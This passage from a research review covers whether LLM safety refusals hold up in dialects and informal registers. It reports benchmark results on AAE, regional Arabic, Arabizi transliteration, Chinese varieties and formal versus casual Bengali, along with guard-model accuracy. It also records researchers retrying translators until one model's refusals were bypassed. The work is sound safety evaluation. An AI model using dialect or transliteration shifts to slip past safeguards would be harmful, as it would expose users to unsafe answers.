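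For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in coding, maths, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the wording was natural, and non-speakers checked that no number or condition had changed. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, has the paired design that safety tests need. These are the percentages of problems that five models solved in late 2024.

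| Model | Standard English | AAE | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |

Every drop except the last is statistically significant by the McNemar test. But scores can drop for reasons other than a failure to understand the dialect. The planning problems account for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's drop. It solved 78% of them in standard English and 31% in AAE. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it solved 66% in AAE, so it must have been able to understand many of the problems it had failed before. In other cases it did misread the dialect. One coding problem in AAE specified a name for the function, and GPT-4o mistook the instruction for a general remark.

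Lin and colleagues also argue that failure to understand AAE does not fully explain the models' worse results. They added typos to the standard problems until they matched the AAE problems in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The two larger models in this test still did worse on the AAE. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a typo can make a word hard to predict but leave it easy to recognise.

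The two English studies reached different conclusions about whether rule-made text exaggerates the problem. When Ziems and colleagues had speakers correct the converted Indian English questions, RoBERTa's score rose from 76.1 to 77.7, so the rules had slightly overstated the drop. Lin and colleagues, however, found that even the heaviest use of AAE grammar rules lowered scores less than rewriting by speakers did. This is probably because speakers in the earlier study only corrected or removed what the rules had changed, while the AAE speakers could also add their own phrases and ways of giving instructions. A safety test built from grammar rules alone could therefore miss much of what makes a dialect request different.

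### Naming a dialect and understanding it

*DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026) introduced a newer benchmark of more than 50,000 dialogues in nine national varieties of English. Native speakers, linguists where possible, rated lists of differences in vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and a language model then applied the approved ones to American dialogues. The raters agreed with eWAVE on only 34% of grammatical features, and judged many of the others dated or exaggerated. The paper prints a sample of Multi-VALUE output that includes "roadside restaurants are often your most good bet authentic, home-cooked meals". A model may have trouble with this sentence because it is broken English rather than because it is in a dialect.

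The researchers gave 17 models, the newest from 2025, a dialogue and a list of dialects to choose from. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, chose correctly about 70% of the time, and Qwen3 8B about a third of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in only 33% of cases and called it American in 31%. Short dialogues often fit several dialects, and the scoring accepts any that fit, which rewards guessing. On the dialogues with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answered "British".

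Oh and colleagues suggest that misidentifying a dialect leads to later failures. Their example is a British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear, and receives trousers. Such mistakes are possible, but few words change meaning so sharply between countries. A model can know that a car park is a parking lot without knowing where the user lives, and mistaking Canadian for American English will seldom affect the meaning. The benchmark does not test whether models misread the dialogues they mislabelled, so the 70% figure does not measure comprehension.

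A system can also identify a variety without understanding it, as work on Tamil shows. Tamil has a literary and a spoken variety, and online the spoken one is mostly written in Latin letters. For *IruMozhi*, Prasanna and Arora (2023) converted 499 sentences from Tamil Wikipedia into Latin letters and had two people rewrite them in spoken Tamil. Turning a literary sentence into a spoken one meant changing the equivalent of nearly half its letters. Simple classifiers that count words and short strings of letters, with no access to meaning, told the varieties apart with about 99% accuracy. On literary Tamil from another dataset, the same kind of classifier was right between 20% and 71% of the time, so it had probably also learned some quirks of the automatic conversion into Latin letters.

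Prasanna and Arora then used a stronger classifier to audit romanised Tamil in CC-100, a large collection of web text for pretraining. It labelled only 23% of the sample as literary. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the classifier recognised only 81.5% of sentences in a literary dataset, but the collection still contains plenty of spoken Tamil. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes training data for Indian languages as mostly formal. That may well be true overall, and the informal text may be concentrated in Latin letters. If safety examples are in literary Tamil, a model could understand requests in spoken Tamil that its safety training never covered.

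It is less clear how well current chatbots understand spoken Tamil. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) points out that benchmarks for standard Indian languages lack paired examples in dialect. Some evidence comes from how well models predict Tamil text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a model trained mainly for Tamil, gives a prediction error of 1.417 bits per character on romanised Tamil mixed with English and 1.034 on modern formal Tamil (lower is better). The final stage of pretraining reduced the error by 12.8% on literary books but by only 1.4% on modern colloquial text. Lower prediction error usually goes with better understanding, but it is not a measure of understanding.

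### Reading and writing dialectal Arabic

*DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) directly tests comprehension of Arabic dialects, using 3,135 multiple-choice questions that people translated into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers tested 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and average accuracy was lower in every dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic. They scored dialect identification separately, so a model's failure to name the dialect did not lower its accuracy on the questions.

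The questions may make the dialects look easier than they are in everyday use. Many of the questions are technical, and translators were told to keep MSA terms where these sounded natural. The MSA and Saudi versions shared 70% of their combined distinct words, while the MSA and Moroccan versions shared 41%. A single result for "dialectal Arabic" could hide a large difference between the Saudi and Moroccan dialects.

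Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2025), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models in eight Arabic dialects and separated four abilities:

- **Fidelity** is whether the model writes in the right dialect. An automatic score combines the identity of the dialect with how far the text departs from MSA.
- **Understanding** is how well the model grasps dialect text, which the researchers measured mainly by having it translate into English.
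- **Quality** is whether the output is fluent and does what the user asked.
- **Diglossia** is how well the model translates between a dialect and MSA.

The models translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect. When translating between dialect and MSA, they did little better than a program that copies the input unchanged, and sometimes worse. Three native speakers, two of Egyptian and one of Syrian Arabic, rated answers from GPT-4o and Command R+. The answers were mostly fluent and did what the prompt asked, but were often not in the right dialect. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models understand dialect better than they write it, mainly because they favor MSA.

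Comparing the two directions of translation exaggerates this gap somewhat, because most models find English easier to write and dialect words have no single correct spelling to match. Two other results support the conclusion. Command R+ wrote more dialect when given five examples, so it already had some of the ability. Its base version, which had no instruction or preference training, also kept closer to the dialect, though partly by repeating the prompt, and it followed requests poorly. The later training seems to have made the model more useful and its writing more standard. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes a competition that uses the same benchmark to encourage models that write better dialect.

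Nacar (2025), in *UI-LEVEL EVALUATION OF ALLAM 34B*, found that a Saudi model usually understood dialect prompts but often replied in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or English. A reply in the wrong variety can therefore reflect preference rather than poor comprehension. The three AI judges in this small test gave perfect marks for dialect fidelity in Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian Arabic, although the sample replies in all three were in MSA or English. Automatic judges may be no more reliable on other questions about dialect.

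The gap between reading and writing appears in English too. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Preference training visibly changed how the models wrote but changed most comprehension benchmark scores only slightly. Safety behaviour, including refusals, could likewise change while comprehension scores stay stable.

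Some dialects are hard for models even to understand. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), open models of several sizes struggled to explain words from the German dialect of Mainz and failed to produce the right dialect word from a definition.

### What the results predict for safety

The best models perform only slightly worse in AAE, so if they comply with many more harmful requests in AAE, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason. A small open model, however, may not understand the dialect of Mainz well enough to give a harmful answer.

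A model that understands a dialect poorly can fail in three ways. It may understand the task but miss the word that makes it dangerous, and so answer helpfully. It may give an irrelevant or garbled reply. Or it may mistake a harmless dialect word for a threatening one and refuse. Comparing responses to harmless and harmful requests in both the dialect and the standard variety helps to distinguish these failures from a gap in safety training.

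| Harmless requests: dialect compared with standard | Harmful requests: dialect compared with standard | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers | Equally frequent refusals | Safety training carries over |
| Equally good answers | More unsafe answers | Safety training does not fully carry over |
| Many irrelevant or garbled answers | Fewer refusals, few usable answers | The model does not understand the dialect |
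| More refusals | More refusals | The model misreads dialect wording as a sign of danger |
| Slightly worse answers | More unsafe answers | Missed harm, a gap in safety training, or both |

The case in the last row is the hardest to interpret and is probably common, since most models in these benchmarks do slightly worse in dialect. Subtracting the drop on harmless tasks from the rise in unsafe answers would not help, because misunderstanding can affect the two differently. A model can fail a planning problem by misreading one condition, but it can often recognise a harmful request from its overall meaning. In other requests the harm depends on a single slang word, and a good average score on maths problems would not show whether the model knows that word.

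A more direct check is to have the model restate each harmful request in the standard variety, in a separate conversation. If the restatement keeps the harmful purpose but the model still complies with the dialect version, it probably understood the request and failed to refuse. If the model refuses only after restating the request, the cause is uncertain, because the restatement may have clarified the meaning or only brought the wording closer to the examples used in safety training.

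## Regional Arabic and Chinese compared with their written standards

Arabic safety tests often cover only Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), for example, tests seven models entirely in MSA. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compares MSA with regional dialects. Its September 2026 version has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and in Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian, Lebanese and Egyptian Arabic. Of the four models tested in all six varieties, three gave unsafe answers more often in dialect, mostly by a few percentage points.

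### How the researchers made the prompts

The researchers collected harmful prompts from nine published datasets and added 100 about defamation, which the datasets barely covered. They then worked in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the English prompts into MSA and rewrote the dialect prompts in MSA.
2. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, judged separately whether each prompt was harmful, and a person settled their disagreements.
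3. People checked that each prompt was harmful and belonged to the right category of harm. They kept 8,270 of 10,754 candidates.
4. Gemini translated each MSA prompt into the five regional varieties, then revised its own drafts to make them more natural and more faithful.

Gemini refused 157 of the translations at first. The researchers used another model to detect these refusals, then retried or switched translators until only two refusals remained. Without this step, the benchmark would have lost some of its most harmful prompts.

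Some of the source prompts were already in dialect, including some that people had typed into a web page for an earlier dataset. That dataset did not record which dialect each person used, so the researchers converted all the prompts to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and had Gemini write new dialect versions. This gave them exact pairs of MSA and dialect prompts but removed the dialect that people had written themselves.

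The benchmark tested three Arabic models in all six varieties: ALLaM 2 (7 billion parameters), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion). It also included Qwen 3.8 27B as an example of a general multilingual model. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the developers' report, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by several further stages, ending with preference training. The report also describes a separate safety filter, FanarGuard. The benchmark tested Fanar without this filter, so the results may not match what users of the full system would see.

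All the models ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. The guard model Qwen3Guard labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe. The main results count controversial answers as unsafe, which raises Fanar's ASR across all six varieties from 4.2% to 9.2%.

### Dialect Shift and Category-Specific Dialect Deviation

The benchmark has eleven named categories of harm, such as hate, privacy and non-violent crime. Another 3,503 prompts fit none of these and do not count towards the main average, which gives each named category equal weight. If ASR(c, d) is the ASR for category c in variety d, then

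macro-ASR(d) = [ASR(1, d) + ASR(2, d) + … + ASR(11, d)] ÷ 11

Dialect Shift (DS) is the change in this average between MSA and a dialect:

DS(d) = macro-ASR(d) − macro-ASR(MSA)

A positive value means that the model is less safe in the dialect. Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD) measures how far the change in one category differs from the average change:

CSDD(c, d) = [ASR(c, d) − ASR(c, MSA)] − DS(d)

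For example, ALLaM was tested on 166 prompts about intellectual property, such as requests for pirated books. It gave unsafe answers to 38 of them in MSA (22.9%) and to 67 in Moroccan Arabic (40.4%), a rise of 17.5 percentage points. Its average unsafe rate rose by only 0.9 points in Moroccan (its Dialect Shift), so the category's CSDD is 17.5 − 0.9 = +16.6.

The eleven CSDD values for one model and dialect always add up to zero, so a large rise in one category lowers the values for the rest. A negative CSDD therefore does not mean that the model became safer. Karnak's ASR on hate prompts rose slightly, from 7.2% in MSA to 7.8% in Lebanese, but the CSDD was −4.4 because ASR rose much more in other categories.

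### Average results for the four models

These are the average ASRs for the three Arabic models, in percent. The last column is the mean Dialect Shift in percentage points, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Dialect mean | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
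| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | +1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 25.4 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing 20,000 random samples from their prompts, with repeats, and recalculating the result for each sample. They kept the six versions of each prompt together, which preserves the pairing.

ALLaM's mean change in attack success rate across the dialects was not distinguishable from zero, although its rate fell significantly in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic. Fanar's mean rate rose by a small but significant amount, and among the individual dialects only the Saudi and Lebanese increases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Karnak was less safe in all five dialects than in standard Arabic.

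Qwen 3.8 was the safest of the four in MSA, with an average ASR of 1.3%, but this rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. The rise is about as large as Karnak's in percentage points but far larger as a ratio, since Qwen's ASR was 2.6 to 4.5 times as high in dialect as in MSA. The narrow-coverage hypothesis predicts this pattern for a capable model with thorough safety training in the standard variety, but ALLaM does not fit it.

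The four models had the same safety ranking in MSA as in the dialects. A developer choosing between them on MSA results alone would have picked the safest one but underestimated how often it gives unsafe answers to people who write in dialect.

### Intellectual property and weapons

Weighting the categories equally gives small ones a lot of influence. The 166 intellectual-property prompts make up 2% of the benchmark but 9% of the average, and the 231 prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives also make up 9% of the average. The next table shows how much the mean shift depends on these two categories. The last three columns are recalculated from the results that Abdelnasser and colleagues published for each category, and the last column weights every prompt in the eleven categories equally.

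| Model | Mean shift (points) | Without intellectual property | Without weapons | Every prompt weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Fanar 2 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| Karnak 1 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +3.3 | +3.0 |

ALLaM's average combines two large changes that partly offset each other. Its ASR on intellectual-property prompts rose from 22.9% in MSA to a mean of 32.6% across dialects, while its ASR on weapons prompts fell from 19.5% to 11.4%. ASR also fell slightly in most other categories. Moroccan was the only dialect in which ALLaM's overall ASR rose, and that rise came entirely from intellectual-property prompts.

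For Fanar, intellectual property accounts for about a third of the rise. The other changes are small and often uncertain, because few answers changed in the smaller categories. Fanar's ASR on Egyptian self-harm prompts, for example, rose by 5.5 points, but only eight answers changed, seven for the worse and one for the better.

Karnak's ASR rose in more categories. On weapons prompts it went from 42.9% in MSA to a mean of 53.3% across the dialects, and Karnak also became less safe on defamation, privacy, self-harm, and violent and non-violent crime. Its ASR on intellectual property hardly changed, but Karnak already gave unsafe answers to 62.7% of those prompts in MSA, which left less room for a rise.

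Qwen had the largest change in any single category. Its ASR on intellectual-property prompts rose from 3.0% in MSA to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects, which alone adds between 1.3 and 2.7 points to its average. On privacy prompts, its ASR stayed between 0.2% and 0.5% in the dialects. Qwen's refusals therefore carried over well for privacy but badly for intellectual property, although the same model had translated both sets of prompts. Its overall ASR still rose when all 8,270 prompts were weighted equally, from 1.4% in MSA to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects.

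The cause of the intellectual-property result is unknown. Perhaps these requests contain fewer alarming words than requests about weapons or self-harm, so a model has to identify them from their overall wording, which dialect changes. If so, prompts with mild vocabulary in other categories should show the same effect, but nobody has checked this yet.

### Machine-written dialect

In a native-speaker audit, 120 Egyptian translations were scored from 1 to 5, averaging 4.98 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.73 for natural phrasing. The lowest average, 4.59, was for authenticity, meaning whether the text was really Egyptian or mostly MSA with a few words changed. Native speakers have not yet audited the other four dialects. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a sample of translations in all five dialects at 98.6 out of 100 for naturalness, but it is from the same model family as the translator, so its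 ratings may favor the translator's phrasing.

*AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic text rewritten to remove abusive language, gives reason for caution about the unaudited dialects. It compares machine-written dialect with reference texts, based on shared words and letter sequences. GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine texts were closer to the Egyptian reference texts than to those of their own region. Gemini's were closest to the right region, but they matched it less closely than its Egyptian texts matched the Egyptian references (similarity of about 0.29, against 0.38). Some of this reflects real overlap between informal varieties. Still, the Saudi, Syrian and Lebanese prompts in SalamahBench may be partly general informal Arabic, so small differences between those columns mean little.

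Results on the audited Egyptian prompts went in the same direction as the averages. ALLaM's ASR fell by 1.6 points in Egyptian, while Fanar's rose by 1.5 and Karnak's by 3.3, though Fanar's rise narrowly missed significance after correction. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to explain the main results. If anything, machine-written dialect that stays close to MSA would understate the difference, as rule-generated text did for AAE in Lin and colleagues' tests.

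A more serious gap is the lack of a second MSA version of each prompt. Each dialect prompt differs from its MSA original in dialect and formality, but it has also been machine-rewritten one more time, and any rewording will change some answers. In Lebanese, Fanar's answers to prompts in the named categories changed from safe to unsafe 213 times and from unsafe to safe 169 times. Rewording alone could explain many of these changes. For Karnak, the counts were 483 and 288, a difference that is harder to explain by rewording because random changes should roughly cancel out.

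Rewording could also bias the results. Many of the MSA prompts come from well-known English test sets, and developers may have trained their models to refuse those prompts or similar ones. If so, rewording the prompts within MSA would also produce more unsafe answers, and some of the apparent effect of dialect would come from unfamiliar wording. Testing MSA paraphrases would settle this, and the same translation system could produce them with little effort.

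### Refusal or misunderstanding

SalamahBench has no harmless prompts, so it cannot show how well each model understands the dialects. This matters most for ALLaM, whose lower ASR in dialect could mean better refusals or worse comprehension. In the multiple-choice tests by Altakrori and colleagues, Command R7B Arabic, a model similar in size to ALLaM, answered 57.7% of questions correctly in MSA and between 50.2% and 55.0% in the dialects. ALLaM's ASR fell furthest on weapons prompts, where a harmful answer needs technical detail that a model could easily leave out if it misunderstood the prompt.

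But misunderstanding a prompt does not always lower ASR, because a guard model may label a fluent but useless answer to a harmful request as unsafe. Nacar found that a larger ALLaM model wrote fluently in several dialects even when its content was inaccurate, and that it was weakest in Moroccan. ALLaM's high ASR on Moroccan intellectual-property prompts could include fluent but useless answers.

Refusal rates for each variety would help separate these explanations, but the published figures combine all six. Overall, ALLaM refused 80% of the prompts, Fanar 69% and Karnak 58%. The remaining safe answers include useful redirection and irrelevant replies. The refusal counts are also rough, because Qwen3Guard's refusal labels matched human labels in only 72.6% of cases.

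### Judge error when the answers are in MSA

To check the guard models, two people labelled 1,440 answers from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, and a third resolved disagreements. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers that at least one guard had flagged, so it contains far more unsafe answers than usual.

| Guard model | Agreement with human labels (%) | Unsafe answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
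| Qwen3Guard | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| Majority vote of all three | 67.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3 | 23.4 |
| PolyGuard | 59.0 | 6.7 |

PolyGuard agreed with the human labels 59.0% of the time, barely more than the 57.6% that a program would score by calling every answer safe. PolyGuard also rated Karnak the safest of the three Arabic models, while the other two guards rated Karnak the least safe. The majority vote does not help because two of its three guards miss most unsafe answers.

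Qwen3Guard, the guard behind the main results, is much better but still makes many mistakes. About 22% of the answers it flagged in this sample were safe according to the human labels. If the guard catches a share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

measured ASR = f + (s − f) × true ASR

When s and f are the same for both varieties, subtracting one measured ASR from the other gives

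measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

Because s − f is less than 1, equal error rates make a real difference look smaller but cannot create one where none exists. If s were 0.90 and f were 0.05, for example, a true rise of 4 points would be measured as 3.4 points.

The error rates were probably similar, because the models nearly always replied in MSA. Human labellers classed 1,418 of the 1,440 sampled answers (98.5%) as MSA. The sample included 1,200 answers to dialect prompts, so at least 98% of those were in MSA. This matches Robinson and colleagues' finding that models tend to write in MSA. Qwen3Guard was therefore given almost entirely MSA answers in both conditions, so any difficulty it has with dialect can hardly explain the shifts for the three Arabic models.

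Its error rates could still differ if dialect prompts produced different kinds of answers, such as vaguer ones that are harder to classify. The researchers published the guards' accuracy for each category of harm, but not for each prompt variety. The strict count also adds some uncertainty, because more than half of the Arabic models' flagged answers were labelled controversial rather than unsafe, and the published shifts do not separate the two.

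The argument from MSA replies also does not apply to Qwen 3.8, because the labelled sample did not include its answers. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.0% of Qwen's answers to Moroccan prompts, against 0.8% to 0.9% for the other dialects and 0.3% for MSA. PolyGuard flagged fewer answers to Moroccan prompts than to prompts in any other variety. If Qwen sometimes replied in Moroccan Arabic, the guards' weakness in that dialect might explain the disagreement. The rise in the other four dialects is better supported, since it appears in the results of both Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, which come from different developers.

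### Prompts written by native speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas et al., 2026), regional teams of native speakers spent six weeks writing 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers then sent a sample of 500 prompts to seven models and used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. It judged between 0.2% (Qwen3.6-plus) and 4.6% (GPT-4o mini) of each model's answers unsafe. The rate was 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for Fanar's second version.

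These low rates suggest that recent models refuse or redirect most harmful requests in natural dialect. They do not show whether the models did better in MSA, because nearly half of the full dataset is in MSA and the researchers did not report unsafe answers separately for each variety. The dataset is also not fully paired, because the teams added dialect versions mainly where the wording differed noticeably from MSA. It has no categories for intellectual property or weapons of mass destruction, the two that changed most in SalamahBench.

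The judge probably missed many unsafe answers. A person relabelled 242 of them and agreed with GPT-5.2 in 77.7% of cases. Since most answers are safe, two judges would often agree by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies a chance agreement of about 60%. Most of the roughly 54 disagreements were answers that the judge had passed as safe but the person considered unsafe. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 answers, so the true rates could be several times higher, though it is hard to say how much higher without knowing how typical the 242 answers were.

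These absolute rates can't be compared reliably across studies. Fanar's ASR was 1.0% here and 9.2% in SalamahBench, which used different prompts, different categories and a stricter judge. The comparison between MSA and dialect within SalamahBench is more informative than either figure.

Zaghouani and colleagues also tested how well classifiers recognise harmful prompts in each dialect. Guard models that check users' messages need this ability because the messages may not be in MSA. The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a small model trained on about a billion dialectal tweets before the researchers trained it on this dataset. Its macro-F1, a score that balances missed harm against false alarms, was at least 0.95 in every variety except Moroccan, where it was 0.85. General chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored only 0.70 to 0.74 overall, even with 14 examples in the prompt.

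The researchers suggest that the classifier had seen too little Moroccan Arabic in pretraining. The makeup of the dataset may also have contributed. In the Algerian and Palestinian parts, every prompt about adult content is harmless and every other prompt is harmful, so a classifier could get a perfect score from the topic alone. The Moroccan part mixes harmless and harmful prompts within the same topics, which is a harder test. But the MSA and Syrian parts do this too, and the classifier scored 0.96 on both, so it probably does have some difficulty with Moroccan Arabic itself.

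All of these dialect prompts are in Arabic script. An older paper, *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024), tested Arabic written in Latin letters. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.5% in standard Arabic to 12.1% in a Latin transliteration, although it misunderstood more than a quarter of the transliterated requests.

### Chinese varieties

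*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), a small study, found that plain translation into Chinese varieties had little effect. Attack success rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner were 0% to 8% in Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, an older literary language, compared with 0% to 2% in English and 2% to 6% in Mandarin. Optimised wording got past refusals in standard Mandarin as well. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes that also found no significant gap between Cantonese and English, in two older open models. A native speaker corrected the Cantonese prompts, and people judged the answers. Neither study rules out an effect as small as the Arabic ones. Xu used 50 requests per condition, so a rise of four percentage points would be two more unsafe answers.

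## Formal and casual Bengali

In the Arabic tests, switching from the standard to a regional dialect changed most models' average ASR by only a few percentage points. Islam and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between two styles of written Bengali. On their benchmark, BanglaSafe, 18 models gave partly or fully harmful answers to 63.3% of harmful requests in formal, newspaper-style Bengali and to 45.8% in casual Bengali mixed with English, even though casual writing is less like the standard text that makes up most safety datasets. Formality alone may not explain the difference, because the two versions also differ in genre and in the purpose they suggest.

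### Five versions of a request

BanglaSafe has 879 prompts in 17 categories of harm, including dowry violence, child marriage, forged certificates and fraud through bKash, a mobile payment service. A harm qualifies if Bangladeshi law explicitly forbids it or if Bangladeshis of very different political and religious views would agree it is harmful. This rule leaves out disputed matters such as blasphemy.

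People wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570 by writing up 114 cases in five versions each. Each version starts from a shared description of the case, not from a machine translation of another version. Native speakers then reviewed every line. Two annotators independently checked 143 of the generated prompts and disagreed about whether seven of them were really harmful.

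| Condition | Prompts | How the request is presented | Latin letters (median share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 173 | a plain query | 100% |
| Institutional English | 165 | a query from a researcher | 100% |
| Formal Bengali | 174 | newspaper reporting, addressed to nobody in particular | 2.9% |
| Casual Bengali | 190 | a plea to a friend or peer, often in an emergency | 7.9% |
| Institutional Bengali | 177 | an official's self-introduction and case-file language | 18.1% |

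The casual prompts use intimate pronouns, colloquial verb endings and particles such as "re" and "to". They are mostly in Bengali script, so they do not test romanised Bengali. The formal prompts use Cholito, the standard modern variety, rather than Sadhu, the older literary one. BanglaSafe therefore compares two styles of modern Bengali, and its results may not apply to Sadhu. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), which treats Cholito as the colloquial side of Bengali diglossia, found that two language models were worse at matching sentiment between Bengali and English when the Bengali was Sadhu.

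### Loose and strict rates

A judge model, also Claude Opus 4.7, gave each of the 15,822 answers one of four labels.

| Label | What the answer contains | Loose rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | an explicit refusal with no practical detail | safe | safe |
| Policy | only law or official procedure | safe | safe |
| Partial | methods, institutions or sources, named in general terms | unsafe | safe |
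| Harmful | usable specifics such as quantities, prices or scripts | unsafe | unsafe |

The loose rate is the share of answers labelled partial or harmful, and the strict rate is the share labelled harmful. There is no separate label for answers that show the model has misunderstood, so they have to be given one of the four labels.

The choice between loose and strict scoring can matter as much as the choice of model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same English outputs. One judge scored outputs from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or higher as successful attacks gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which of two models was less safe.

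These are the BanglaSafe results for all 18 models together. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Condition | Loose (%) | Strict (%) | Partial only (%) | Fully harmful, as % of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 50.4 | 18.7 | 31.7 | 37 |
| Institutional English | 53.4 | 20.8 | 32.6 | 39 |
| Formal Bengali | 63.3 | 13.5 | 49.8 | 21 |
| Casual Bengali | 45.8 | 7.7 | 38.1 | 17 |
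| Institutional Bengali | 55.7 | 14.0 | 41.7 | 25 |

Formal Bengali has the highest loose rate, but its strict rate is lower than that of either English condition. Islam and colleagues conclude that formal Bengali produces more general, hedged information but not more usable detail. That is true compared with English. But formal Bengali also has a higher strict rate than casual Bengali (13.5% compared with 7.7%), which accounts for a third of the 17.5-point difference between their loose rates.

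### The language effect changes sign

A reader might want one number for the effect of switching from English to Bengali. The table gives several.

| Comparison | Change in loose rate (points) | Change in strict rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Bengali minus direct English | 63.3 − 50.4 = +12.9 | 13.5 − 18.7 = −5.2 |
| Casual Bengali minus direct English | 45.8 − 50.4 = −4.6 | 7.7 − 18.7 = −11.0 |
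| Institutional Bengali minus institutional English | 55.7 − 53.4 = +2.3 | 14.0 − 20.8 = −6.8 |

Models are less safe in formal Bengali than in English by the loose rate, but safer in casual Bengali. They are safer in every style of Bengali by the strict rate. A study that tested only one Bengali style with one cutoff could have reported either result as the effect of language. The strict rates may also be lower because models write Bengali less well and so leave out specifics they would give in English.

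The averages also hide opposite changes in individual models. These are the loose rates for seven of them, in percent.

| Model | Direct English | Formal Bengali | Casual Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5 | 37.9 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.1 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 87.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.5 | 90.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.4 | 38.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4 | 42.5 | 25.3 |
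| Qwen3 8B | 87.9 | 77.0 | 51.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4, both from Google, account for nearly two-thirds of the average rise in unsafe answers from English to formal Bengali. Without them, the rise would be 5.4 points instead of 12.9. On average, the models gave fewer unsafe answers in casual Bengali than in English, but 6 of the 18 gave more. The first four models in the table were fairly safe in English and less safe in both Bengali styles, as one would expect if their safety training covered English better than Bengali. Qwen3 8B answered most of the harmful requests in English, so it had little safety to lose. The closed models in the test are mostly small or older, and the rates do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

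The difference between formal and casual Bengali is much more consistent. The loose rate was higher in formal Bengali for 17 of the 18 models, with a median gap of 17.6 points. The exception was TigerLLM 1B, a tiny Bengali model that gave few unsafe answers in either style.

Islam and colleagues also compared matched prompts, which gives a gap of 17.0 points over 3,132 pairs of answers. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which for yes-or-no outcomes looks at the same changed pairs as the McNemar test. Let a be the number of pairs that were unsafe only in formal Bengali and b the number that were unsafe only in casual Bengali. The published difference and effect size then give

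(a − b) ÷ 3,132 = 0.170

(a − b) ÷ (a + b) = 0.573

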